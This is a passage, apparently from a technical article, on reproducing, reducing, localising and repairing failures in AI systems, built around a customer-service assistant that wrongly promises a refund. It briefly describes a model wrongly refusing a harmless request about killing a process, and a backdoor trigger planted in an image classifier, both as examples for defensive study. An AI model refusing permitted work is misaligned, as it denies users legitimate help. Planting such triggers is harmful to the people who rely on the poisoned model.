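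The telephone company's rule has a similar gap, because "within 30 days of purchase" could count from the order or from the delivery. A customer who orders a phone on 1 July, receives it on 25 July and asks for a refund on 10 August is asking 40 days after the order but only 16 days after the delivery. No change to the assistant can resolve this, so someone responsible for refunds has to decide which date counts.

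The request of 20 August is simpler. The records are real, the reply clearly promises a refund, and the purchase is too old under any reading of the rule, so the fault is in the assistant.

### Failures that occur only sometimes

If a failure occurs in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance of not seeing it in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Ten reruns will miss a failure that occurs in 5% of runs about 60% of the time. Engineers need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. For a failure that occurs in 1% of runs, they need 299. A few clean reruns are therefore a poor reason to dismiss a customer's complaint. The formula also assumes that runs are independent, so if the system stores its first reply and reuses it, repeating the request adds no information.

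The wrong promise on 20 August occurs in 90% of reruns, so it is easy to reproduce. The engineers will next remove pieces of the input, checking each time whether the smaller version still fails. Each check needs a yes or no answer, so they define "fails" as at least 3 wrong promises in 5 runs.

When the true failure rate is 90%, this rule gives the right answer 99.1% of the time, compared with 90% for a single run. The rule also protects against stray failures. If a harmless version of the input led to a wrong promise in 5% of runs for an unrelated reason, the rule would count it as failing only about once in 900 tests.

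The same rule would work poorly for a rarer failure. A version that fails in 30% of runs would fail at least three runs out of five only 16% of the time, so the engineers would usually record it as a pass. They have to measure the original case's failure rate before choosing the rule.

### Delta debugging

Andreas Zeller and Ralf Hildebrandt published the standard reduction algorithm, called ddmin, in 2002. It divides the input into groups and looks for groups that it can discard:

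1. Split the current items into two groups.
2. Test each group alone. If one of them fails, keep only that group and return to step 1.
3. Otherwise, leave out each group in turn and test the rest. If the rest still fails, discard the group that was left out and repeat from step 2 with the remaining groups.
4. If nothing in steps 2 and 3 fails, split the items into twice as many groups, or into single items if there are too few, and return to step 2. Stop when every group is already a single item.

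The engineers apply this to the eight context items from the refund request. For each test, they give the assistant the customer's question with only the chosen items, repeat the run five times and apply the three-failures rule. They already know all eight items together produce the wrong promise, and they check that the question with no items does not. The table leaves out repeated combinations, because the engineers can reuse the earlier result.

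| Tests | Items given to the assistant | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 / 5, 6, 7, 8 | Neither fails; split into four pairs |
| 3–6 | 1, 2 / 3, 4 / 5, 6 / 7, 8 | None fails; leave out one pair at a time |
| 7 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | Fails; discard 1 and 2 |
| 8 | 3, 4, 7, 8 | Does not fail |
| 9 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | Fails; discard 7 and 8 |
| 10–13 | 3 / 4 / 5 / 6 | None fails; leave out one item at a time |
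| 14 | 4, 5, 6 | Does not fail |
| 15 | 3, 5, 6 | Fails; discard 4 |
| 16 | 3, 6 | Fails; discard 5 |

Items 3 and 6, the superseded policy page and the purchase date, remain. Tests 10 and 13 already showed that neither item alone reproduces the failure, so the algorithm stops after 16 tests.

Running each of the 16 tests five times takes 80 runs. The engineers can stop a test as soon as three runs agree, which reduces the expected total to about 50. One run per test would take only 16 runs, but four of the tests involve combinations that really do fail, and the engineers would have a 34% chance of misjudging at least one of them. If they misjudged test 16, for example, they would end with items 3, 5 and 6 and waste time on an irrelevant document.

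For an input this short, a simpler method needs fewer tests than ddmin. Removing one item at a time, and putting it back if the failure disappears, takes eight tests. Two more confirm that neither remaining item causes the failure alone. But ddmin needs fewer tests when the input is long and few of its items matter. If one item out of 1,024 causes the failure, repeated halving finds it in at most 20 tests.

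Reduction can also take many more tests. If the algorithm has to remove items one by one and always tries the removable item last, *n* items take about *n* + (*n* − 1) + … + 1 tests, or roughly *n*²/2. For 100 items, this is about 5,000 tests.

### What a minimal result means

ddmin returns a "1-minimal" input, meaning that removing any single item makes the failure disappear. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) explain in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* that a smaller failing input may still exist. Suppose items 1 and 2 together cause a failure, and item 5 alone causes the same failure. The algorithm tests items 1 to 4 first, reproduces the failure and discards the rest, including item 5. It ends with items 1 and 2, although item 5 is a smaller failing input.

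*SkillReducer* (2026) uses ddmin to shorten the descriptions that tell an agent when to use a particular skill. It states a stronger guarantee, that no smaller part of the result keeps the property under test. The guarantee assumes that adding material never undoes that property, which is often false for prompts. For instance, adding the current policy page to items 3 and 6 might lead the assistant to refuse the refund after all.

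A minimal reproduction also covers only one case. *ProbeAgent* (2026) describes a complementary test for agents. The method builds new tasks that keep the suspected trigger but change its surroundings, checks that each task is valid, and tests whether the agent repeats the error. In the paper's example, an agent computes a total but stops without saving the required report.

The telephone company could do this by changing the purchase date. If the date reader takes the month first, it reads 07/05, meaning 7 May, as 5 July. The purchase then appears to be 46 days old on 20 August, so the assistant should again promise a refund if the old policy page is present. A purchase on 08/06 is read as 6 August and appears to be only 14 days old, so the assistant would promise a refund even without the old page. The company could not have learned from the original customer's case that the date mistake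 alone can cause the failure, because that case needed both mistakes.

### Reduction when results vary

Valle and colleagues studied reduction on two systems whose behaviour varies between runs. One uses a randomised search to decide which lift answers each call in a building. The other is a small wheeled robot in a simulator, where timing and physics calculations differ slightly each time.

The basic method first groups the original input's failures by kind, since one input can fail in several ways, and selects the most frequent kind. It then runs each shortened input 30 times by default. One statistical test checks whether the shortened input fails about as often as the original or more often, and another checks whether the failures have similar characteristics. At 30 runs per input, the telephone company's reduction would have taken 480 runs.

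A faster version runs a shortened input once and provisionally accepts it if the result resembles the original failure. It does the full set of runs later and goes back a step if they do not confirm the result. On the lift system, this lowered the median reduction time in all six scenarios, though the difference was statistically significant in only two.

The shortened lift inputs also reproduced the failure more often than the originals, which each contained a full day of traffic with between 3,105 and 6,558 passengers. Valle and colleagues explain that removing irrelevant events also removes the random variation they introduce. The same may happen with the refund request, where items 3 and 6 alone could produce the wrong promise in more than 90% of runs. The engineers should therefore measure the failure rate again after reduction so that they have a proper baseline for judging the repaired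 version.

This method only moves the starting point of a sequence closer to the failure, so it always keeps an unbroken stretch. Applied to the eight context items in order, it would keep items 3 to 6, even though items 4 and 5 are irrelevant.

### Prompts

Removing part of an input can make the rest invalid. Suppose a prompt encloses a document between an opening and a closing tag. If a reducer removes only one of the tags, the software may reject the prompt, and the failure disappears for a reason unrelated to the fault. The reducer may therefore keep both tags, even though the failure would still have occurred with both removed.

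The usual solution is to remove whole units, such as complete documents or messages. Hierarchical delta debugging does this for programs and web pages by following their grammatical structure. *Input Reduction Enhanced LLM-based Program Repair* (2025) lists reducers for several kinds of input, including C programs and logical formulas, and notes that adapting a reducer to each new format takes time and expertise. Examples in a prompt are convenient units because each one is self-contained. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) uses delta debugging to look for the smallest set of examples that a prompt needs.

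A reduced prompt can also fail for a different reason than the original. If the algorithm had been allowed to remove the company's standing instruction, it could have deleted the 30-day rule, and the assistant might then have promised a refund because the rule was missing. The engineers avoid this by keeping the instruction and the customer's question unchanged and reducing only the context.

This problem arises in *DDOR* when it reduces wrongly refused requests. In one example, a model refuses to answer the harmless question "How do I kill a python process running in the background?" Delta debugging reduces the prompt to "kill", which identifies the trigger but is no longer a harmless request that the model should answer. To get usable test cases, another model writes new, harmless prompts around such fragments, and several models then check that they are harmless.

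### Agent runs and images

The steps of an agent's run depend on one another. If step 20 creates a file and step 50 reads it, deleting step 20 from the record leaves step 50 with a result it could not have obtained. Wang and colleagues therefore rerun the commands and file edits they keep, in order, in a fresh copy of the agent's working environment, so that every result comes from the environment and not from the old record. The agent then continues on its own until it stops.

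They tested this on 298 failed attempts by a coding agent to resolve problems reported in real software projects. The median run had 129 steps. Removing steps one at a time from a run that long could take more than 8,000 replays, so a language model proposed which steps to keep. They replayed each proposal and counted it as a reproduction only if exactly the same tests failed as before.

The median failed run shrank to 8 steps, and 79% of the runs had a smaller version that passed the check. The language model's first proposal was good enough in 69% of them. However, nobody tested whether each remaining step was necessary, so these shorter versions may not be 1-minimal in ddmin's sense.

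The check must require a shortened run to fail all the tests that the original run failed. In one case, the original run had 103 steps and failed 14 tests. The model first proposed keeping 8 steps, then 12, but both versions failed only 5 of the 14 tests. A check for any failure would have accepted the first version. A different selection of 12 steps failed all 14. Even the stricter check can accept a version in which the coding agent edits nothing, because the original problem remains unsolved. In 5 of the 235 accepted versions, the failure appeared without any edit by the agent, so those versions can't be used to identify which edit was wrong.

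Images raise another difficulty, because every pixel must have some value. Blacking out part of a picture adds a black patch, which may itself cause the network to give a wrong output. Engineers can avoid this if they have a similar picture for which the network's output is correct. They treat each pixel that differs between the two pictures as an item, and remove it by copying in the corresponding pixel from the similar picture.

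This works especially well for rules that require a network to keep its answer when no pixel changes by more than a set amount. Restoring a pixel never increases a change, so every intermediate picture stays within that limit. This method is also close to the original use of delta debugging, which *DDOR* traces to the search for the difference between a passing run and a failing one.

### Whether a concrete case helps the repair

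The experiment mentioned earlier from *Neurosymbolic Auditing* is the most direct test of whether a concrete counterexample helps a model correct its mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 65 questions about the dialysis machine, and a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, translated the answers into logic for the solver. After a wrong answer, Sonnet had up to five further attempts. The researchers compared four kinds of feedback between attempts:

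| Feedback after a wrong answer | Correct at first | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 of 65 (49.2%) | 36 of 65 (55.4%) |
| A message that the answer was rejected | 35 of 65 (53.8%) | 38 of 65 (58.5%) |
| The violated requirements | 30 of 65 (46.2%) | 52 of 65 (80.0%) |
| The violated requirements and a counterexample | 30 of 65 (46.2%) | 64 of 65 (98.5%) |

The last two rows differ by 18.5 percentage points, or 12 of the 65 questions. The first attempts give a rough idea of how much of this could be chance. All four groups used the same prompt at that stage, with the model at its least random setting, and still got between 30 and 35 answers right. A difference of 12 is clearly larger than that spread, though 65 questions about one machine are a small sample.

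It is less clear why the counterexample helped. The paper defines it as a state of the machine that satisfies all the requirements but contradicts the model's answer, so every required action must appear in it with the correct value. In one question, the dialysis fluid is at 43°C, and the machine must sound an alarm, activate bypass mode and disconnect the filter from the fluid. If the model mentioned only the alarm, the counterexample would show the machine taking all three actions. The feedback also listed where the model's answer conflicted with the counterexample. The model therefore received much of the correct answer along with an example of its error. The solver that supplied this feedback also marked the final answers, so the test rewarded agreement with the solver.

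A failing input seldom contains its own solution in this way. The reduced refund request shows which two items produce the wrong promise, but someone who knows the rule has to supply the correct reply. Castle and Rubeck's method is closer to the experiment because the coding agent receives the approved output with the failing case.

The experiment also did not vary the size of the counterexample, so it cannot show whether reducing a case helps the repairer. Wang and colleagues offer a little evidence. In one test, a model used their tools to improve a coding agent, which then solved 32.7% of new tasks. When they removed the reduction of failed runs, the accompanying diagnosis and the record of earlier fixes, the agent solved 30.9%. When they removed only the record, it solved 30.3%. Each figure comes from a single attempt at improving the agent, and Wang and colleagues warn that repeated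 attempts can differ by several points, so the comparison does not establish that reduction helps.

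## Naming the module suspected of causing the failure

The telephone company's engineers used delta debugging to narrow the context to two items that together produce the wrong promise. They still need to know which module to repair, and several could be at fault. The retriever supplied item 3, the date reader processed the purchase date in item 6, and the language model wrote the reply containing the promise.

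### Three different questions

Engineers who ask which module is responsible may want to know where the failure appears, what caused it, or which change would fix it. These questions often have different answers. The wrong promise appears in the reply. Its causes are the superseded policy page, the misread date, and arguably the language model, which followed the old page even though its standing instruction contains the 30-day limit. The engineers could fix the failure by stopping the retriever from returning superseded pages or by correcting the date reader. They could also add code that counts the days from the original order and blocks any promise after day 30, although the failure did not involve any such code.

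*DAAF* describes a similar case in which a retrieval step works as designed but returns outdated material because an earlier rule selected it. The error appears in the log at the retrieval step, but the fix is to change the rule or the document.

The methods for naming a module differ in which of these questions they can answer. The table lists the methods from weakest to strongest evidence.

| Method | What it requires | What it can establish |
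|---|---|---|
| Reading the log | One failed run | Where a reader thinks the run went wrong |
| Spectrum-based scores | Many passing and failing runs | Which parts are active mainly in failing runs |
| Gradient and causal scores | Access to the inside of a network | Which weights or neurons influence the wrong output |
| Replacing a part and rerunning | A replacement, and a way to repeat the run | Whether that change mends the failure |

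### Reading the log

One way to identify the module at fault is to read the log of the failed run, which requires no further runs. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models do this. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems in which several agents cooperate to answer questions. For each run, experts named the agent responsible and the step at which it made the "decisive error", a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If a run contained several such mistakes, the experts chose the earliest.

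In the refund case, both the retrieval and the date reading fit this definition, since correcting either would usually prevent the promise. The label would go to whichever module ran first, so it would be unique only by convention.

The three experts applied the definition by studying the logs, which took 84 hours in total. A model's score therefore measures its agreement with expert readers. The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and discussed those until they agreed.

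GPT-4o then searched the same logs in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading one step at a time until it reported a mistake, or repeatedly choosing which half of the log contained the mistake. Reading the whole log worked best for naming the agent, with 53.5% correct on average, compared with 20.6% for random choice. Reading one step at a time worked best for naming the step, but averaged only 14.2% correct, compared with 11.6% for random choice. In the longest logs (93 to 130 steps), all three methods missed almost all of the decisive errors.

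The results were more useful in aggregate. On the only hand-designed system in the dataset, all three methods correctly identified the agent that most often made the decisive error. A team with many failed runs may therefore learn from the logs which module to examine first, even if it can't rely on the answer for any single run.

Newer models do better, but finding the exact step remains difficult. In *DAAF*'s 2026 tests, DeepSeek-V4-Flash read the logs of the hand-designed system one step at a time and named the right step in 24.1% of them, compared with about 8% for GPT-4o, though the two sets of experiments may differ in other details. The best method in the 2026 tests reached 25.9% on the same logs and 48.0% on the logs of automatically generated systems.

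Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* that the question of which step caused a failure often has no single right answer. They asked three experts to independently mark every faulty step in 289 failed runs, and the experts differed in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, the agents begin a task by writing code. An analyst who thinks they should have searched the web first calls this a mistake, while another considers it a reasonable start and blames a later step.

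In et al. rank each step by the share of experts who marked it, instead of forcing the experts to agree. Steps that all three experts marked come first in the queue for repair. When they sampled a language model several times, its answers covered many of the experts' different views. They conclude that the low scores on Who&When came from its single-answer labels, not from weakness in the models.

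The disagreement among experts is convincing, but that conclusion seems too strong. A model has more chances to be right when it may name several steps and several steps count as correct. Scores on Who&When also rose later, although its labels had not changed, which suggests that the earlier models were part of the problem.

### Spectrum-based scores

Engineers with many logged runs can look for parts of the system that are active in failing runs but not in passing ones. Programmers have long used this method, spectrum-based fault localisation, to find faulty lines of code. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) applies it to multi-agent systems.

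A common formula for the comparison is the Ochiai score:

score = *f* / √(*F* × (*f* + *p*))

Here *f* and *p* are the numbers of failing and passing runs in which the part was active, and *F* is the total number of failing runs. The score is 1 if the part was active in every failing run and no passing run, and 0 if it was never active in a failing run.

Suppose the telephone company logs 100 refund requests, of which 20 end in a wrong promise.

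| Part | Failing runs | Passing runs | Ochiai score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever returns the superseded policy page | 16 | 4 | 16 / √(20 × 20) = 0.80 |
| Date reader converts a date written in figures | 15 | 30 | 15 / √(20 × 45) = 0.50 |
| Language model writes the reply | 20 | 80 | 20 / √(20 × 100) = 0.45 |
| Warranty lookup runs | 2 | 18 | 2 / √(20 × 20) = 0.10 |

The superseded page ranks first and the date reader second. The language model takes part in every run, so its score depends only on how often the assistant fails, whether or not the model is at fault.

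These scores are useful only if the requests vary. If the engineers rerun the request of 20 August 100 times, every part is active in all 90 failures and all 10 successes, so every part scores 0.95. The scores also can't separate parts that always appear together. If the retriever returned an old page of shop opening hours whenever it returned the old policy page, the harmless page would score 0.80 as well.

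### Scores for layers and neurons

Researchers estimate how strongly each weight or neuron in a neural network influences the wrong output. Counting how often each weight is active helps little, because most weights take part in every calculation.

*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which compares 16 repair methods, describes two well-known ways to identify the part of a network suspected of causing a failure. Arachne uses gradients, which measure how much the network's error would change if one weight changed slightly. It selects weights that have more effect on the inputs the network gets wrong than on those it gets right. CARE estimates each neuron's causal influence on whether the network has the required property by considering what the output would be if the neuron took a different value.

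The two approaches can disagree because a gradient describes only tiny changes. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 whenever its total input is negative, and the total for the failing input is −0.1. A tiny change to one of its incoming weights leaves the output at 0, so the gradient for that weight is zero. A larger change would make the total positive and might correct the answer.

*Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a faulty network with a clean version of it. The main example is a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker plants during training. For example, a small block of pixels in the corner of any picture might make the network classify the picture as a fish. The clean version is the network before the attack.

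Both versions process the same picture with the trigger. For each neuron, the method estimates a Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much one member of a group contributes to the result. The value is the member's contribution averaged over the orders in which the members could join. Exact calculation would take far too long for a large network, so Sun and colleagues use a fast approximation.

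A neuron's score is the absolute difference between its contributions in the clean and attacked networks. A neuron that contributes 0.05 in the clean network and 0.90 in the attacked one scores 0.85. The method averages these scores over each layer to find the layers the attack affected most, then picks the highest-scoring neurons in those layers. In one test, repair worked best with 20 neurons. Smaller selections left out neurons that the repair needed, and larger ones made it harder to search for new weights.

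The method needs a version without the fault for comparison. A team has one if the previous implementation handled the failing case correctly. If the fault was there from the start, the team may have no suitable version.

### Replacing a part and rerunning

Engineers can use a high score to decide where to look, but they have to make a change and rerun the system to find out whether the change helps. *DeepProv* (Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues, 2025) does this inside networks by altering the outputs of selected neurons without changing the weights. In some of its tests, switching off a single neuron improved a network's resistance to deliberately misleading inputs by 20%.

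For agents, *DoVer* (2025) tests a diagnosis made from the log by changing the run at the suspected point and checking whether the outcome improves. The agent system must be able to save its state partway through a run and resume from there, which took considerable work to add to existing software. *DoVer* also uses a judging model for part of the check, so some of its verdicts may be wrong.

The telephone company can replace whole modules. Its engineers prepare a new retriever that leaves out superseded pages and a new date reader that reads the day first. They run the request of 20 August many times with each combination of old and new modules and count the acceptable replies.

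| Version | Acceptable replies |
|---|---|
| Original system | 10% |
| New retriever only | 80% |
| New date reader only | 70% |
| Both | 85% |

Repairing the retriever alone would gain 70 points, and repairing the date reader alone would gain 60. Either repair is nearly enough, because the system usually makes the wrong promise only when both modules make mistakes. Engineers might therefore call whichever module they repaired first "the responsible module," even though that phrase doesn't identify a single module here.

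The separate gains add up to 130 points, but replacing both modules gains only 75. Shapley values divide those 75 points between the modules by averaging each module's gain over the two possible replacement orders.

| Order | Retriever adds | Date reader adds |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever first | 80 − 10 = 70 | 85 − 80 = 5 |
| Date reader first | 85 − 70 = 15 | 70 − 10 = 60 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 42.5 | 32.5 |

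The retriever's value of 42.5 points is its fair share of the total gain, but it does not predict the effect of any actual repair. Replacing the retriever gains 70 points if the old date reader is still in place and 15 if the date reader has already been replaced. An engineer with time for only one repair should compare the gains from replacing each module alone, which are 70 points for the retriever and 60 for the date reader.

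In any system with only two modules, the gap between the Shapley values equals the gap between the separate test results, so both methods rank the modules in the same order. Here, both gaps are 10 points (42.5 versus 32.5, and 80% versus 70%). If the engineers ran each version 100 times, they could be sure that each replacement helps, but not that the retriever matters more, because the margin of error on the gap would be about 12 points.

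Even with both replacements, 15% of replies are still wrong, so some other part must contribute. The standing instruction is a natural candidate because the language model sometimes fails to follow it. The engineers could test a new instruction as a third replacement, but each added replacement doubles the number of combinations, from 8 versions for three replacements to 1,024 for ten. They could instead pick a few orders at random and add the replacements one at a time, which takes only 11 versions per order for ten replacements.

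Testing one module at a time can also miss a fault completely. Suppose another customer bought her phone on 8 July, and the record gives the date as 08/07. On 20 August the purchase is 43 days old, but the old date reader reads the date as 7 August and calculates that the purchase is 13 days old. With only the new retriever, the assistant applies the current policy to a purchase that seems to be 13 days old and promises a refund. With only the new date reader, it applies the superseded 60-day policy to a purchase that is 43 days old and still promises a refund.

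For this customer, either mistake alone is enough to cause the failure, so the engineers have to correct both. If replacing either module alone left acceptable replies at 10% and replacing both raised them to 85%, testing each replacement separately would show no gain, but each module's Shapley value would be 37.5 percentage points. The engineers therefore have good reason to replace both modules, even though the second replacement adds little for the original customer.

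### Learning from thousands of replacements

Rerunning many combinations for every new failure takes a lot of computation. *DAAF*, which researchers at Tencent published in September 2026, does the reruns in advance and trains a model to predict from a log which replacement would help.

The researchers used a simulated telecom support service in which an agent helps customers with technical problems. They registered five assets, parts of the system that persist from one request to the next, and prepared a replacement for each:

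- the agent's instruction
- a template for its system prompt
- the main policy document
- the procedure for technical support
- a setting that lets the agent call several tools at once

For each of 220 training tasks, they drew two random orders of the five replacements. Adding the replacements one by one produces six versions of the system per order, from the original to the version with all five. They ran each version twice, which makes 24 controlled runs per task and 5,280 in total. Comparing each version with the next gave them an estimated Shapley value for each asset on each task, or 1,100 values. They then trained a small network to predict these values from the request, the log and descriptions of the assets.

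The test used 114 other tasks, of which the original system failed 83. The researchers compared *DAAF* with GPT-5.6 Luna, which read the log and the list of replacements and chose one directly. They also reran the unchanged system to see how many failures would disappear by chance.

| Method | Correct asset ranked first | Failures recovered | Newly broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged system, rerun | – | 12.05% | – |
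| Language model reading the log | 40.96% | 35.74% | 19.35% |
| *DAAF* | 80.72% | 62.65% | 3.23% |

An asset counts as "correct" if replacing it reliably turned the failure into a success in separate tests, and a failure could have more than one correct asset. Choosing at random would have been right 37.35% of the time, so the language model reading the log did barely better than chance. With five assets, that rate means nearly two replacements per failure worked on average. The refund case is therefore not unusual in having more than one possible repair.

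These are strong results, but one asset, the support procedure, may account for much of them. Replacing it alone changed the outcome in 52.20% of training runs, while each of the other four replacements did so in between 0.53% and 1.25%. A rule that always replaced the support procedure might therefore have scored well on the test tasks. The reported comparisons include random choice but not this rule, so they do not show how much *DAAF* learned about individual failures.

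*DAAF* is also meant to recognise when a system needs no change, but the evidence that it can is weak. Its detector scored 56 at separating failed runs from successful ones, where guessing scores 50. The combined score for detection and diagnosis, 68.02%, is exactly what the detector would produce by calling for a change on all 114 tasks, including the 31 that had succeeded.

When the researchers reran the unchanged system, it completed 28.66% of all tasks, including 12.05% of those it had failed before. It must therefore have failed about 27% of the tasks it had previously completed. With *DAAF*, that rate was only 3.23%, so its replacements seem to have made the agent more consistent.

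### Effects that depend on other changes

In the training runs, 11.36% of replacements changed the outcome on their own, compared with 31.02% when other replacements were already in place. For 515 pairs of task and asset, replacing the asset had an effect in some combination, but testing each asset alone would have found only 59 of them. The second telephone customer, who needed both repairs, shows how testing assets one at a time can miss an effect.

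For 472 of the 1,100 values, the measured effect was positive in one order and negative in the other. A change to the telephone company's instruction could likewise help or harm depending on the order. A new instruction telling the assistant to follow the time limit on the retrieved policy page would do harm while the retriever still returned the superseded page, but would help once the retriever returned only the current page.

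Chance probably explains some of these changes. The original system failed many tasks almost every time, so replacing a minor asset alone seldom made a visible difference. Once other replacements had made success more likely, two runs of the same version could easily have ended differently. The four minor assets also had fairly similar rates in combination, between 21% and 31%, although they are very different assets. With only two orders and two runs per version, the researchers could not separate real interactions from random variation in individual tasks.

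At least one interaction held up in a later test. The training runs suggested that a new instruction would help after the support procedure had changed. When the researchers added it to *DAAF*'s first repair on the test tasks, the share of recovered failures rose from 62.65% to 81.53% (95% confidence interval for the gain: 10.84 to 26.91 percentage points). In training, the instruction alone had changed the outcome only 0.53% of the time, so a team that tested each asset separately would have had little reason to try it.

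The results cover five assets on one benchmark. *DAAF* chooses from a list of replacements that the researchers prepared in advance. If the fault lies in something outside the list, it can at best report that it found no suitable repair. The telephone company would have to build the new retriever and the new date reader before it could train such a system to choose between them.

### Whether locating a fault shows where to edit

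The methods for neurons rest on the assumption that the best place to change a behaviour is the place that produces it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this assumption on facts stored in a language model and found almost no support for it.

Researchers have used a technique called causal tracing to locate facts in a model. In one example, the model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle", an answer it gives a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the words "The Space Needle" lowers the probability to 0.001. The researchers then copy the internal values of a few neighbouring layers from the original run into the noisy one and measure how much of the probability returns. If it rose to 0.462, those layers would have restored half of what the noise removed. Layers that restore a large share presumably carry the fact.

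The main experiment tested GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, on 652 facts that it recalled correctly. For each fact, the researchers edited the weights of one layer at a time to insert a false answer, such as "Sweden" for the location of a university in Madrid. They then compared the success of each edit with the tracing result for the same layer.

At layer 6, where the editing method normally makes its change, the correlation between the tracing result and editing success was −0.13, so edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing located there. In most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

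The first comparison may have left tracing little variation to explain, because the editing method succeeded more than 96% of the time, on average, at every layer tested except the last. Hase and colleagues repeated the comparison with other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The choice of layer then explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped most when the editing task closely copied the tracing procedure, including its noise.

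Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers have built up. The telephone company's extra code for blocking late promises would work similarly, preventing the failure without removing its cause. In their view, tracing still shows where the model carries a fact, but this is a different question from where to change it. They also warn that the result may not hold for larger models or other kinds of knowledge.

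More recent work shows that choosing the right place to repair can matter a great deal. Sun and colleagues repaired networks by changing the highest-scoring neurons, the same number of random neurons, or the lowest-scoring ones.

| Fault | Highest scores | Random | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in an image classifier | 99.12% | 0.51% | 0.05% |
| Misleading inputs to an image classifier | 95.00% | 0.48% | 0.66% |
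| Racial bias in an income predictor | 90.80% | 36.36% | 16.67% |

The figures measure how far each repair reduced the fault, and they don't necessarily contradict the earlier result. Random neurons may lie in layers with little influence on the fault, so part of the advantage could come from choosing the right layer, which Hase and colleagues also found to be important. A backdoor also differs from an ordinary fact, because comparing the network before and after the attack shows what the attack changed.

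*DAAF* learns the effects of replacements by trying them, so it has direct evidence about which changes help. When the researchers removed this knowledge but kept the failure detector, the share of failures recovered fell from 62.65% to 4.42%. Causal tracing, by contrast, measures the effect of restoring a model's internal values, so an engineer still has to assume that editing the weights in the same place will work.

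None of this later work repeats the experiment on stored facts, so it does not overturn the finding of Hase and colleagues. It does suggest that engineers should choose which module to change based on the kind of change they intend to make. The telephone company's engineers can record that a new retriever raised the share of acceptable replies to this request from 10% to 80%, and that a new date reader raised it to 70%. That record is more useful to whoever makes the repair than a statement that the retriever caused the failure.

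## Making the repair and counting what it breaks

The telephone company's engineers know how much a new retriever or a new date reader would improve the replies to the request of 20 August. They don't yet know how either change would affect replies to requests that the assistant already handles well. A repair can correct one failure and cause several others, so the engineers need to measure both effects before they choose.

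### Repair as an optimisation problem

Repairing a neural network means choosing new weights. Let θ₀ be the current weights, θ the new ones, and *x*₁ to *x*ₙ the stored counterexamples. As before, *Y* is the set of permitted outputs. The repair problem is then:

minimise *D*(θ, θ₀) subject to *N*_θ(*xᵢ*) ∈ *Y* for every *i* from 1 to *n*

*D* measures the size of the change, such as the number of weights that differ or the largest change to any one weight. Another version minimises the task loss, the network's error on its original training data, under the same conditions. Minimising *D* needs no training data, so it suits a team that received a finished network, but the task loss is closer to what users care about.

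Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin, in *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks*, give a network small enough to repair by hand:

*N*(*x*) = −1 × max(0, 2*x* + 8) + 5 × max(0, −3*x* − 7) + 2

The rule is that an input of 0 or less must give an output of 0 or less. For *x* = −3 both hidden neurons have the value 2, so the output is −2 + 10 + 2 = 10, which breaks the rule.

Suppose an engineer may change only the last layer, which contains the numbers −1, 5 and 2. Lowering each of them by 2 gives an output of exactly 0 for *x* = −3, and any repair of this layer that fixes that input must change at least one of the numbers by 2 or more. But the repaired network still breaks the rule at *x* = −4. The value of the second neuron grows without limit as *x* falls, so a repair that satisfies the rule everywhere has to lower the 5 to 0 or less. Setting both the 5 and the final 2 to 0 is enough.

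| Last layer | Largest change | Output for −3 | Output for −4 | Output for 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, 5, 2 (original) | – | 10 | 27 | −8 |
| −3, 3, 0 | 2 | 0 | 15 | −30 |
| −1, 0, 0 | 5 | −2 | 0 | −10 |

The last column shows the side effect of each repair on the input 1, which the rule does not cover. Ideally, a repair would leave the output for this input at −8. The repair with the smaller weight change moves it to −30, while the repair with the larger weight change moves it only to −10. A small change in the weights can therefore cause a large change in behaviour, so engineers have to measure the change in behaviour separately.

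### Retraining on counterexamples

The simplest way to repair a network is to add its counterexamples to the training data. In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, Dreossi and colleagues (2018) generated artificial pictures of cars on roads, kept those that a network got wrong, and retrained it with them included. The method works with any network that a team can retrain.

Training also requires a correct output for each counterexample. Zavatteri and colleagues calculate one by moving the wrong output the shortest distance that satisfies the rule, so that the new example stays close to the original data. In their example, the output for −3 moves from 10 to 0, and the pair (−3, 0) joins the training data. They then sample more points around the new pair, keep those that satisfy the rule, retrain the network and run the verifier again.

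Adding an example does not guarantee that the retrained network gets it right, since one example among thousands barely affects the average error. Penalised retraining gives the counterexamples more weight by minimising this total:

task loss + λ × (amount by which the stored counterexamples break the rule)

The number λ sets how heavily a violation is penalized. Suppose a network has a single adjustable weight *w*, its task loss is *w*², and the stored counterexample requires *w* to be at least 1. With λ = 1, the total *w*² + (1 − *w*) is smallest at *w* = 0.5, which still breaks the rule. With λ = 2, the minimum is at *w* = 1, which satisfies it. *SpecRepair* (Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues, 2022) raises the penalty until the stored violations disappear, then uses a verifier to look for new ones. This suits networks that are too large to calculate the new weights exactly but small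 enough to verify. Training can stall before it satisfies every counterexample, and the team then doesn't know whether a repair exists.

### Calculating the new weights

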